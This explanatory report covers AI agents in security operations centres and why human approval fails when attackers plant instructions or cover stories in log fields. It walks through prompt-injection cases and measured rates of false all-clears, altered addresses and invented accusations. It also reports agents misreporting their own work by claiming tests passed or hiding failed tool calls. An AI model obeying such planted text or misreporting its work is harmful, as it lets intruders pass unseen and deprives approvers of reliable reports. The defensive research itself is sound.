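# Human approval of AI security decisions when the approver sees a summary written from attacker-controlled evidence

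## What does a person approve when an AI agent handles a security alert?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from telemetry, meaning the logs, events and files that sensors and systems record, such as web requests, login attempts and the programs that start on each laptop. Detection software compares telemetry with known signs of attack and raises an alert when something matches. Someone then has to work out whether the alert reflects a real intrusion. If it seems to, the SOC may turn to containment, which means limiting the suspected attack, for example by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account. If the alert looks harmless, an analyst usually closes it by marking it as resolved, and nobody normally looks at it again.

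AI agents now do much of this investigating. An agent here is a language model with access to tools. It can search logs, look up addresses in threat databases and use the results of one query to choose the next. It then writes a summary, which is its own account of the incident and its reasoning, and recommends a response. Many organisations stop the agent there with an approval gate, where a person must approve or reject the proposed containment or closure. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, calls this the right pattern for most organisations.

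*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025, in which security practitioners mostly described using language models as advisers and making the decisions themselves. One senior analyst's team had cut the initial sorting of an alert from around 45 minutes to under two, but still did not let the model take any action. Only five posts described pipelines that handled whole classes of task with almost no human involvement. Nobody can verify the posters' identities, and vendors have since released more autonomous products, but the main commercial products still offer the option of requiring human approval.

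Human approval protects an organisation only if the approver can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Attackers make this difficult because they write part of the telemetry the agent bases its reasons on.

### One alert, step by step

In February 2026 Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, described an agent that they had built while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. One of their examples follows a real alert from beginning to end. A network sensor had seen a machine inside the university exchanging encrypted traffic with an outside address. The traffic matched a signature for a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access, and the match produced an alert. The agent then took these steps:

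1. It pulled the records of traffic between the two addresses from Splunk, one of the SOC's log platforms. (The trade calls such a platform a SIEM, for security information and event management.)
2. It asked VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners, about the destination. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain name and none flagged the numerical address.
3. It searched a second platform, Microsoft Sentinel, for the machine's internal address.
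4. It used the network's address-assignment records to find the name of the device that held that address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report. The machine was probably under an intruder's control, the agent concluded, and the SOC should contain it and block the outside domain and address.

An analyst became involved only after the sixth step. They read the report and could accept it or send the agent back with further instructions.

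It is easy to see why a SOC would want this. Most alerts are false alarms, and clearing one by hand means moving between several tools that do not talk to each other. On eight test tickets the manual work took about 105 minutes in total and the assisted work about 68. (The researchers tested their own tool on themselves, so the saving is only indicative.)

Commercial agents follow a similar sequence faster. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that by default waits five minutes after an alert for late events to arrive, then finishes in about a minute on average. It starts with a quick assessment of the alert's details, and if the alert looks low-risk, it ends the investigation without gathering the wider evidence that might have contradicted that assessment.

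### Text that the attacker chose

A log entry mixes things the system observed with things an outsider supplied. A web server observes the time of a request and the address at the other end of the connection, but it copies the browser's description of itself from the request, where the sender can write anything. A login system likewise records whatever user name someone typed. The browser description and the user name are attacker-settable fields. Telemetry that contains such fields, or that an attacker could influence in some other way, is tainted evidence. Most tainted evidence is accurate. The label refers to who could have written the content, so it applies even when the sensor works correctly and records exactly what the attacker sent.

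A human reader would find a sentence in the user-name field odd, but a language model can treat it as an instruction because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the data a model reads to change what the model does or outputs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) treats injection through logs as a separate class because the hostile text is inside the evidence the model has to analyse. Delivery is also unusually easy, since a SOC collects attack traffic on purpose, whereas text planted on a web page reaches a model only if the model visits that page. Patel adds that email bodies and ticket notes can also carry injected text. Google's default list of logs for automatic investigation includes web firewall logs from Cloudflare and F5 and the logs of OpenSSH, a common remote-login program. Attackers therefore have a route to the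 model, though how often the injected text succeeds has to be measured.

Two invented cases show what an attacker could gain.

In case A, an outsider attacks a company's web server with requests built to make it run commands. In each request's browser description, the attacker writes that the traffic is part of an authorised security test, worded like a note from the company's own staff. Companies do hire testers to attack their systems, so the claim is plausible. The agent describes the activity in its summary as a scheduled test and recommends closing the alert.

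In case B, someone makes hundreds of failed login attempts on a company's remote-access system from an outside address. The attempted user names contain text that leads the model summarizing the records to name the company's payroll server as the source. The agent concludes that an intruder controls the payroll server and recommends isolating it. If the analyst agrees, the defenders will take a server offline that has nothing wrong with it.

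### Action, reason and evidence

In each case, the approver answers one yes-or-no question but has three things to check. The action is what will happen, and to which machine or alert. The reason is the claim that justifies the action. The evidence is the records that the reason is based on, along with their provenance, meaning where each record came from and who could have written it.

| | Case A | Case B |
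| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Close the web-server alert | Isolate the payroll server |
| Reason | The traffic is an authorised test | The failed logins come from the payroll server |
| Evidence behind the reason | A browser description that the attacker wrote | User names that the attacker typed |
| Record that would settle it | The security team's own schedule of tests | The source address that the login system noted for itself |

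An approver can make the wrong decision even when the screen describes the action accurately, because the reason shown beside it can be false. For example, a button that offers to isolate the payroll server may do exactly that, but the stated reason for isolating it may still be wrong. Engineers can guarantee that the description matches the action by having code outside the model generate it from the actual command (trusted rendering) and by making the approval valid only for that command (binding). Neither measure prevents the approver from being shown a false reason.

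The three can disagree even when there is no attacker. In another ticket that Banstola and colleagues describe, an alert warned of a possible attack on the database behind a web server, disguised with a function called REVERSE. The agent relied on the signature match and the outside address's bad reputation, classified the alert as malicious and recommended isolating the host. The analyst read the report and told the agent to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", and the agent withdrew its conclusion. The proposed action had been clear from the start, but a single record was enough to show that the reason for it was wrong.

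That correction worked because the traffic record contained no planted text. In case A, an analyst who tells the agent to look again sends it back to the field that contains the planted text, and the agent may well give the same answer. The analyst would have to ask for evidence the attacker could not alter, such as the test schedule.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers some evidence on which of the three parts analysts overrule. It compares an AI companion's drafts in a SOC with the reports that analysts finally filed. The companion's content reached the closing report on 91% of tickets, its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Analysts who rejected an action generally filed all of the companion's investigation and evidence but cut the closing recommendation. The study found no case in which an analyst added or escalated an action beyond the companion's recommendation.

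These figures don't measure how carefully analysts read the evidence, since an analyst may check a paragraph thoroughly and leave it unchanged. But when analysts made corrections, they corrected towards doing less. Such a habit gives some protection in case B, where the analyst might strike out the recommendation to isolate a payroll server, but none in case A, where the agent already recommends doing nothing.

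### An outage or an unobserved intruder

Containing a device by mistake disrupts something that was working. According to Microsoft, a device isolated by Defender loses all internal and external network communication except the traffic Defender needs to manage it. This is a nuisance on one person's laptop, but on a payroll server it may delay everyone's pay.

Vendors built approval gates largely to reduce the risk that a false alarm interrupts operations. When CrowdStrike (2023) added a human-approval step to its automated workflows, it said this risk made many security teams reluctant to automate. In its example, a chief information officer does not want the SOC to cut off executives' devices by mistake, so the workflow pauses for those devices and gives an approver 50 minutes to decide. Microsoft manages the same risk in its automatic isolation by requiring high confidence, setting a time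 limit and releasing the machine automatically. It also supports the feature only on workstations, so the payroll server in case B would not be covered, and the decision would go to a person or to some other automation.

When an isolation causes an outage, staff notice and complain, somebody finds the isolation in the action log, and an administrator lifts it. The disruption can be serious, but it is usually temporary.

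When an alert is wrongly closed, there is no visible sign of the error, because the alert has left the queue and the web server keeps serving pages. Meanwhile, the intruder continues the activity that the alert had caught. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond their first foothold, and that the fastest it has recorded took 27 seconds. Microsoft reports that in an incident at the direct-selling company QNET, Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first detection, without human approval. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal credentials and secure lasting access. Microsoft has an interest in promoting its own product, but the sequence it describes is ordinary, and a wrongly closed alert gives an intruder far more time than a slow approval does.

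A proper justification has to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), which sets out how to test agents on SOC work, requires an agent to defend its containment choices by balancing data security against availability and business continuity. The agent must cite concrete evidence, such as log records, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. In case A, the correct prediction is an intruder on the web server, but the planted text works by making inaction look harmless.

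Yet products often put weaker checks on closing an alert than on containment. Google's *Agentic Automation* shows customers how to build a workflow that branches on the agent's verdict. In its example, the workflow closes an alert automatically if the agent calls it a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst if the agent's confidence is low or medium. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges real open for a person. Some of the alert types it can handle are still in preview. They include possible exploitation of a web service and password spraying (trying common passwords across many accounts), which closely resemble cases A and B.

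Under either arrangement, case A might never reach a person. The confidence threshold is not an independent check either, because the confidence comes from the same analysis that the planted text has distorted.

Even when a person decides, they commonly close the alert. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. The analysts knew their own network and may have been right every time. But an attacker who steers an agent towards closing an alert wants the decision that a busy SOC makes most readily.

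### What the approval screen holds

The vendors' own documentation gives a fair picture of what an approver sees, although customers can configure much of it.

| Screen | What the AI produces | Where the underlying records are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, guided response card | Recommended action, its target, the reason | Off the card; the incident page is alongside |
| Microsoft, triage agent card | Verdict and key evidence for it | More alert details behind a menu on the card |
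| Google, investigation panel | Verdict, confidence, explanation, next steps | One click away, through a "View alert" control |
| CrowdStrike, Charlotte AI triage | Verdict, confidence score, recommendation, explanation | Traceable from each answer, according to CrowdStrike |
| CrowdStrike, human-input step of 2023 | Nothing | Only the fields that the workflow's author selected |

When an analyst opens an incident page, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, generates guided responses as a set of cards in a pane on the right. One card may recommend classifying the incident as a false positive, and another may recommend containing a device. Each card holds both the AI's reason for the action and the button that applies it, so an analyst who wants to test the reason has to leave the card and work through the incident page. The triage agent's card also has a control that displays the steps the agent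 took before reaching its verdict. These steps help the analyst follow the agent's logic, but they are less useful for spotting planted text, because they can look orderly even when the first record the agent used was false.

Google's approval gate is part of a playbook, the company's term for a fixed sequence of automated steps. According to Google's *Triage and respond to cases*, a playbook can stop for manual approval before it isolates a host, or stop at a yes-no question. In the guide's example, the question is whether to escalate a case or close it. The analyst reads the agent's summary, finds a verdict of a highly likely true positive with specific indicators to support it, and confidently chooses to escalate. The analyst never opens a log record in the example, but could have done so from the investigation panel, where the agent's timeline is in the same view and the alert's details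 are one click away. In case A, the documented routine of reading the summary and then deciding leads the analyst to close the case.

CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* states that its Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default and that customers choose which actions must wait for approval. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in September agents that investigate together and deliver a single verdict with response actions already staged, leaving the decision to the analyst. The company puts the accuracy of its alert triage above 98%, measured by agreement with the decisions of its own expert analysts. This is good evidence about everyday alerts but weak evidence about alerts that an attacker has written to mislead the agent.

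The university system described by Banstola and colleagues instead tells its agent to include all raw log data and tool outputs in separate sections of the report, so the analyst doesn't have to search for them. But the model also writes those sections, and it could omit or change a line if it has misread a record or followed an instruction in one. The system logs every tool call separately, and that log is safer to check against.

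The human-input step that CrowdStrike introduced in 2023 needs no language model. The workflow's designer chooses which details the approver should have, and CrowdStrike suggests the command line, the VirusTotal score, the host name and the file path. The workflow sends them in a notification, through Slack in CrowdStrike's example, with a link to a page where the approver can approve, decline or escalate. The approver reads accurate copies of these fields instead of a model's summary of them. But an intruder who runs a program on a machine chooses its command line and often its file path, so even an accurate copy can contain text that the attacker chose.

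One clear advantage of copied fields is that the approver can see when a recorded value looks wrong. In case B, the login system recorded a passage about the payroll server where an attempted user name should be. An approver who saw that field would probably stop to wonder why, but the summary contains only the conclusion the model drew from the passage.

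## How does an attacker's text change the summary?

A language model receives the SOC's instructions and the log records as one stream of text, so software can only mark the boundary between them with more text. It can put tags around the records and add a warning that everything between the tags is data, but an attacker can write text that looks like those tags and warnings.

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the form input separately, so the input cannot become part of the command. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that language models have no such separation. Safeguards only make a model less likely to follow instructions in the data.

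Even if a model never follows instructions in planted text, it may still treat false claims in that text as true. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish between these two effects, and one sentence can have either. If a note on a suspect's computer states that someone has already checked a file and found it irrelevant, a human examiner will read this as a claim to verify, while a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. A plain false claim contains no instruction, so filters that look for instructions won't detect it.

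In one of their demonstrations, an examiner asked a small local model whether a case contained any pictures labelled as rhinoceroses. It contained two. The model answered that there were none, because a planted note claimed that the animals were triceratopses and told the reader to disregard the label. The model could not check, since the forensic tool passed it only text, but anyone who opened the photographs would have seen the truth at once. (This was a single run, and the model did mention the note in its answer.)

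Attackers can plant text in logs without special access. *Poisoning the Watchtower* assumes an attacker who has no credentials, cannot change stored logs and does not know how the SOC words its instructions. The request that attacks the server also delivers the planted text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes another route, in which an ordinary user enters input that makes an application fail, and the application copies it into its error log. Either way, the planted text reaches everything that reads the log later, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes.

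Length limits may not help much either. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company tried to log in to a Windows machine with a user name and a domain name that were each 120 characters long. The documented limit for the user name was 20 characters, but Windows recorded both names in full.

At least one commercial product has had this weakness. Matan (2025), in *Read Between The Logs*, showed that the text a browser sends to identify itself could affect Google's Gemini Cloud Assist when a defender asked it to explain a log entry. Google has fixed the flaw.

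### Four results

Planted text can damage a summary in four ways, which lead an approver towards different mistakes.

| Result | What the summary does | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False verdict | Calls an attack harmless | Closing the alert |
| Omitted attack | Describes the activity but leaves out or plays down the attack | Closing the alert or giving it low priority |
| Altered fact | Reports a real event with the wrong address, machine or user | Blocking or isolating the wrong thing |
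| Invented case | Presents something harmless as malicious | Isolating a healthy machine, or investigating it while the attack continues elsewhere |

The summary in Case A contains a false verdict. In Case B, the change begins with an altered fact, the source of the failed logins, and grows into an invented accusation against the payroll server. An omitted attack may be the hardest change to notice, because every sentence in the summary can be true.

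### How often one small model gave way

*Poisoning the Watchtower* measured false verdicts and omissions. For each test, the researchers generated 120 records of attacks such as command injection and password guessing, and planted text in one field of each record that an attacker could set. They then had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label a record, summarise it or recommend a response.

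The planted text took one of four forms:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, worded like a note from the SOC's own staff
- an imitation of trusted structure, such as a marker that seems to end the log, followed by what looks like an official verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

The researchers also compared four ways of handling the records. They pasted them in without protection, put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted, added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases, or kept the tags but forced the answer into a pre-written form. A summary counted as a failure if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the record contradicted. The failure rates for summaries were as follows:

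| Defence | Direct order | False authority | Imitated structure | Disguised order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 49% | 96% | 0% |
| Tags and warning | 5% | 44% | 75% | 0% |
| Tags, warning and filter | 15% | 35% | 27% | 0% |
| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 0% | 24% | 38% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model described the attacks acceptably every time the planted text had no effect, so a general inability to summarise such records can't explain the 96%.

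By the researchers' count, the model used an explicit "benign" label in almost none of those 96%. Instead it left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched summaries for a benign label would therefore miss nearly all of them. The count may be too strict, because in the one failed summary that the researchers quote, the model wrote that the traffic had been classified as benign. They also don't report how many summaries omitted the attack and how many only played it down.

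Labelling had a different weak point, false authority, which led the undefended model to label 68% of the attacks benign, compared with 17% for imitated structure. Tags and a warning cut the 68% to 15%, but with fixed answers it was 33%. When the model recommended a response, the same two kinds of text led it to advise against acting in 34% and 39% of undefended cases. The researchers suggest that summaries are more vulnerable because the model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt.

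Restricting the model to fixed answers still left 38% of summaries wrong under imitated structure. The model can't write whatever the attacker wants, but the attacker can still mislead it into choosing a permitted answer that leans towards benign. This version also lacked the phrase filter, which may explain why it did worse here than the filtered version. Across all tasks and types of text, the average failure rate was 26.6% without protection and 11.8% with fixed answers.

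### The format of the answer

A stricter format worked much better in the experiments that Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026. Nakajima tested agents that examine a computer after a suspected break-in. The agent used a forensic tool called Velociraptor to list the computer's scheduled tasks, which are programs set to start at certain times. One task contained text that imitated the end of the tool's output and then ordered the agent to report that it had found no threat. Nakajima gave four models four versions of the analyst's request and ran each combination 50 times, making 800 trials. The agent gave the false all-clear at these rates:

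| Requested answer | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured form | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual comment | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Nakajima summarises the top row as about 0% across all models. That is wrong for gpt-oss-120B, which gave the false all-clear in 6 of 50 trials. For the other three models, 50 trials without a false all-clear can't rule out a true rate of several per cent.

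Restricting the answer nearly stopped this attack but left 38% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, most likely because the attacker's aim fitted the permitted answers only in the latter. Nakajima's form had fields for whether the machine looked suspicious, how confident the agent was, its reasons and the tasks worth noting. The attacker used the planted text to demand a particular sentence, which had no natural place in that form. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the attacker wanted a reassuring answer, and the permitted answers already included one.

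Nakajima's structured request differed from the casual one in content as well as format. It listed specific signs for the agent to look for, such as elevated privileges and odd file paths, whereas the casual request was for a one-sentence impression and perhaps a reason. The extra guidance may explain part of the structured request's effect. The two studies also used different models and planted texts.

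A harder test would plant text with an instruction to answer "false" in the field for suspicious activity. Nakajima reports no such test, so the low rates apply to an attacker who did not tailor the text to the form. A form also cannot verify that the address in its source field is correct.

### Changed addresses and invented suspects

LevelBlue showed that text planted in three kinds of record could make a model alter facts. In a web server's log, LevelBlue planted instructions to replace the visitor's address with another one and not to mention the change, and the model followed both. A different model did the same with a failed login on a remote-access service.

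The third demonstration closely resembles case B. The user-name and domain fields of a failed Windows login contained text instructing another model to change the source machine's name to "PAYROLL" and to change its address. The summary reported both false details, then recommended checking the false address for signs of compromise. It also listed the account as "Administrator" and left out the long passage that followed the name in the log, which was evidence of tampering. An approver would have seen what looked like an ordinary failed login from the payroll workstation.

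LevelBlue shows only four responses, from three unnamed models, and did not warn the models that the logs might contain hostile text. The demonstrations show that an attacker's text can change a summary, but they don't show how often this works, least of all on current models.

The clearest example of an invented accusation comes from Nakajima. The planted text named a legitimate scheduled task, which keeps Microsoft's Edge browser up to date, and told the agent to report it as suspicious and explain why. The agent made up the reasons. An attacker therefore does not have to write a convincing case against an innocent program, because the model can write one in the same professional tone as its accurate reports. Nakajima measured only the false all-clears, so there is no success rate for this attack either.

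### Newer models resist orders better than cover stories

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones often refuse the cruder attacks. Shah planted commands, presented as fixes for a fault, in cloud logs and gave the logs to agents that could run commands while debugging. Shah ran 160 trials on each of eight models. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86% of its trials, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant, in none.

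Recognising an attack evidently isn't enough to stop a model from acting on it. Sonnet recognised planted text in 115 of the 160 trials, yet in 31 trials it ran some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. It ran no such command in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it despite the zero result, though the rules were crude pattern matching. Breitinger and colleagues saw a clearer example, again in a single run. Their local model identified a planted note as a possible attack, then contacted the attacker's web address anyway.

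Shah measured the models' actions rather than their summaries, and a model could refuse a planted command but still repeat in its summary the false explanation that came with it. Separate filters offered little help in the study. Microsoft's caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested summaries on more recent models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. It used 64 poisoned cases for each task. Without a defence, 8% to 23% of the summaries failed, far below the worst failure rates for gpt-4o-mini. Triage, where the model had to choose a severity level, failed in 27% to 56% of cases.

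This reverses the earlier finding that summaries are the weaker task, but scoring accounts for at least part of the reversal. A severity label had to match the correct one exactly, while a summary could pass with half the required points. The triage failures also include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Triage failure rates were 19% to 25% when counting only cases that a model got right on clean evidence and wrong on poisoned evidence.

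A SOC also can't simply delete whatever looks suspicious, because in security work a strange string may be the attack itself. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares removed suspected planted text and did nothing else, triage got worse on all four models, and Claude's failure rate rose from 53% to 73%. They attribute this to the loss of context that the model needed.

Cover stories are harder to filter because they contain no orders. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took malicious Windows programs and added a passage that never runs and describes the program as a legitimate security product. Real security products also monitor other programs and record activity, so the story explained the suspicious features without hiding them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the unmodified programs malicious, but it rated 30 of those 35 benign once the story was added. Direct orders in the same place changed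 none of the 35 verdicts.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly kept their verdicts but lowered the severity and their stated confidence, which could still lower a case's priority in an analyst's queue. Choi and colleagues also tried telling the model to verify claims, which roughly halved the benign verdicts, but 43% of the malicious programs were still judged benign. When the attacker's story worked, the model followed its instructions and reasoned in an orderly way to the wrong conclusion, so an approver reading that reasoning would have little cause for suspicion.

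Such claims don't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

The most recent evidence comes from Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. In November, Canale tested Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on alerts from a simulated company network. The instructions told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed orders planted in the logs led Flash-Lite to close one attack. They did not lead Gemini 4 to close any, and in some cases they made it more suspicious.

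Canale then used a second model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder controls and tried again if the alert stayed open. Its only feedback was whether the alert had been closed. The texts that worked were plausible explanations, such as authorised maintenance with a ticket number. Of the attacks that each model caught without planted text, the attacker got Flash-Lite to close 22% on the first try and 56% within eight tries. It got Gemini 4 to close 17% on the first try, and three more tries did not increase that share.

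The Gemini 4 result comes from only 24 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below 17%. But it is the closest available test of case A on a current model, and it shows that cover stories still sometimes work. Real attackers seldom learn whether a SOC has closed an alert, but they don't need that feedback for a first attempt. They may also be able to rehearse, since Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial product usually ships the same prompts to every customer. The attacker takes a risk, though, because more than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious.

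### Misleading summaries without an attacker

Canale also ran the two models on alerts with no planted text. Of the 39 attacks the detection software had found, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 (31%) and Flash-Lite for 17 (44%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. The simulated network contained a lot of legitimate activity that resembled an attack. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but in doing so they also explained away real intrusions.

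Both models cited only events that existed, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. The models had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. An approver who checked only that the cited events existed would have found no problem.

An agent's summary can also give a poor account of the agent's own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions, using sessions from a collection of 5,851 with real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

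A summary has to leave things out, so these figures do not show that the reports were false. It is more telling that reports matched the work when agents followed their stated plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The equivalent for a SOC agent would be a report implying that it had made a check it had only planned.

Some reports made unsupported claims. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another claimed that the agent had sent changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are, because their automated method of checking them agreed poorly with human judgement.

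In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, to see what agents report when they cannot do the job. Nobody told the agents to lie or planted any instructions. When the tool for reading a file was broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Agents guessed the answer, switched to another source without mentioning it, or created a file and presented it as the one they had failed to download.

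These tasks came from fields such as medicine and law, and the models are now more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to a current SOC agent. But SOC agents face the same obstacles when a log search times out or a record has expired. If the agent doesn't report the failure, the approver may take "no further suspicious activity" to mean that the agent searched and found nothing.

Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made unreported failures more frequent. This complicates the case for structured forms, which did well against Nakajima's planted text. A form that accepts only a verdict and supporting reasons gives the agent nowhere to report that it could not read the log. A SOC that uses such a form should at least add a field for failed searches and records the agent never saw.

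## How much protection does approving from the summary alone give?

Approving from the summary alone gives almost no protection if tampered summaries read like accurate ones. Suppose an approver must decide whether to close an alert and sees only a summary describing it as harmless. Most such summaries are accurate, but a few describe an attack as harmless because text planted by the attacker changed what the model wrote. The approver wants to refuse those few and approve the rest, but has only the wording to go by.

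### Identical text gets identical treatment

Suppose that tampering leaves no trace, so that every possible wording is equally common among tampered and honest summaries. The approver might refuse summaries that mention maintenance, those that sound too confident, or one in twenty at random. Under any such rule, the chance of refusal depends only on the wording, so the approver refuses the same share of tampered summaries as of honest ones. This is also true of an expert, who may refuse different summaries from a novice.

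*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for software that reads text by more than one author and decides what an AI agent may do. The proof assumes only that the decision depends on nothing but the text and possibly chance, so it also covers a person who reads only the summary.

They also prove that when tampered text differs somewhat from honest text, the two refusal rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of text. This distance is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between a text's share of the honest texts and its share of the tampered texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text occurs in both.

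Here is a small invented example, which sorts summaries into three kinds:

| Content of the summary | Share of honest summaries | Share of tampered summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific explanation, such as a ticket number | 70% | 60% |
| General explanation only | 28% | 28% |
| Explanation that contradicts another detail | 2% | 12% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is 10 points, or 0.10. An approver who refuses only the contradictory summaries refuses 12% of the tampered ones and 2% of the honest ones. Refusing the general explanations as well raises the rates to 40% and 30%, but the gap is still 10 points, which is the largest possible under any rule based on these three kinds of summary.

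*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same mathematics to software meant to detect AI-written essays. The overlap between the two distributions is a property of the evidence, so a better reader can approach the limit on accuracy but cannot pass it. At a distance of 0.10, even the best possible reader would misjudge 45% of an equal mix of honest and tampered summaries.

### A worked example

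The following inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

- Approvers receive 1,000 requests to close an alert, and 20 of the alerts are real attacks.
- Every attacker plants text, and it succeeds 38% of the time, which was the failure rate for summaries with fixed answers under imitated structure in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.
- When the planted text fails, the summary reports the attack and the approver keeps the alert open.
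- Tampered summaries read exactly like honest ones.
- Approvers refuse 5% of the honest requests.

The agent describes 7.6 of the 20 attacks as harmless (20 × 0.38). Approvers refuse 5% of these, the same rate as for honest requests, so 7.2 attacks pass (7.6 × 0.95).

Those refusals give no more protection than rejecting one request in twenty at random. Approvers send back 49 harmless alerts and, on average, 0.4 attacks. About 7.7 in every 1,000 harmless-looking requests were attacks before the review, and the proportion is the same among the requests they approve.

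A stronger model reduces the number of attacks that reach the approver but doesn't make the approver any better at spotting them. At the 17% first-try success rate that Canale measured against Gemini 4, the agent would describe 3.4 attacks as harmless, and the approver would let 3.2 of them through.

Now suppose that approvers sometimes open the raw record before approving, and that they detect 90% of the attacks when they do.

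| What approvers do | Calculation | Attacks that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read only the summary | 7.6 × 0.95 | 7.2 |
| Also open the record for 20% of requests | 7.2 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.90) | 5.9 |
| Also open the record every time | 7.2 × (1 − 0.90) | 0.7 |

The middle row is disappointing because approvers have to choose which records to open. If they choose based on the summary, they still can't pick out the tampered cases, and they would open about 190 records to find 1.3 attacks. Giving priority to important machines would limit the damage from a missed attack, but it would not reveal which summaries an attacker had influenced.

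The result also depends heavily on the 90% figure, which is probably too high because the raw record also contains the attacker's cover story. Only experiments with people can give a realistic figure.

### Approvers know things that the summary leaves out

A real approver may also have a calendar of planned changes, a list of the company's machines and years of experience. This is a good objection to the calculation, because the approver can then check the summary against the calendar. Two summaries with the same wording may differ in whether the calendar supports them, so the distance between honest and tampered cases can be much larger than the wording alone suggests. In case A, an approver who finds no test on the calendar has a strong reason to refuse.

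In the worked example, outside knowledge reduces the 7.2 attacks in proportion to how often it exposes the false story. Suppose half of the false stories make a claim that the calendar can contradict, and approvers check the calendar 60% of the time. They would expose 30% of the stories, and about 5.1 attacks would pass. If they exposed 80% of the stories, 1.4 attacks would pass.

Looking up a claim from the summary works best when the claim is specific and the attacker can't read or change the record used to check it. An intruder who has already read the change calendar can choose a real maintenance window. If the summary omits the attack, there may be no claim to look up.

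Experience can help in case B, where an analyst may know that the payroll server never connects to the remote-access system. But in the worked example, experience also misleads approvers into treating harmless-looking summaries as safe to approve, because more than 99% of approvals are correct and the wrong ones usually produce no complaint.

The closest measurement is in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which tested 15 language models as approvers of an agent's actions. Each model saw the user's original request and a description of the action. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description, and 98% when separate code produced it from the action itself. In one test, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. All 15 models approved the email when the agent's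 description left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when shown both recipients.

The models knew what the user wanted in both versions, but only one screen showed a fact that conflicted with it. Because the approvers were models and the descriptions concerned actions rather than reasons, the percentages may not apply to SOC analysts. But the same problem arises in a SOC, where even an analyst who knows every machine on the network can't notice a wrong source address if the summary leaves it out.

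### Clumsy tampering leaves clues

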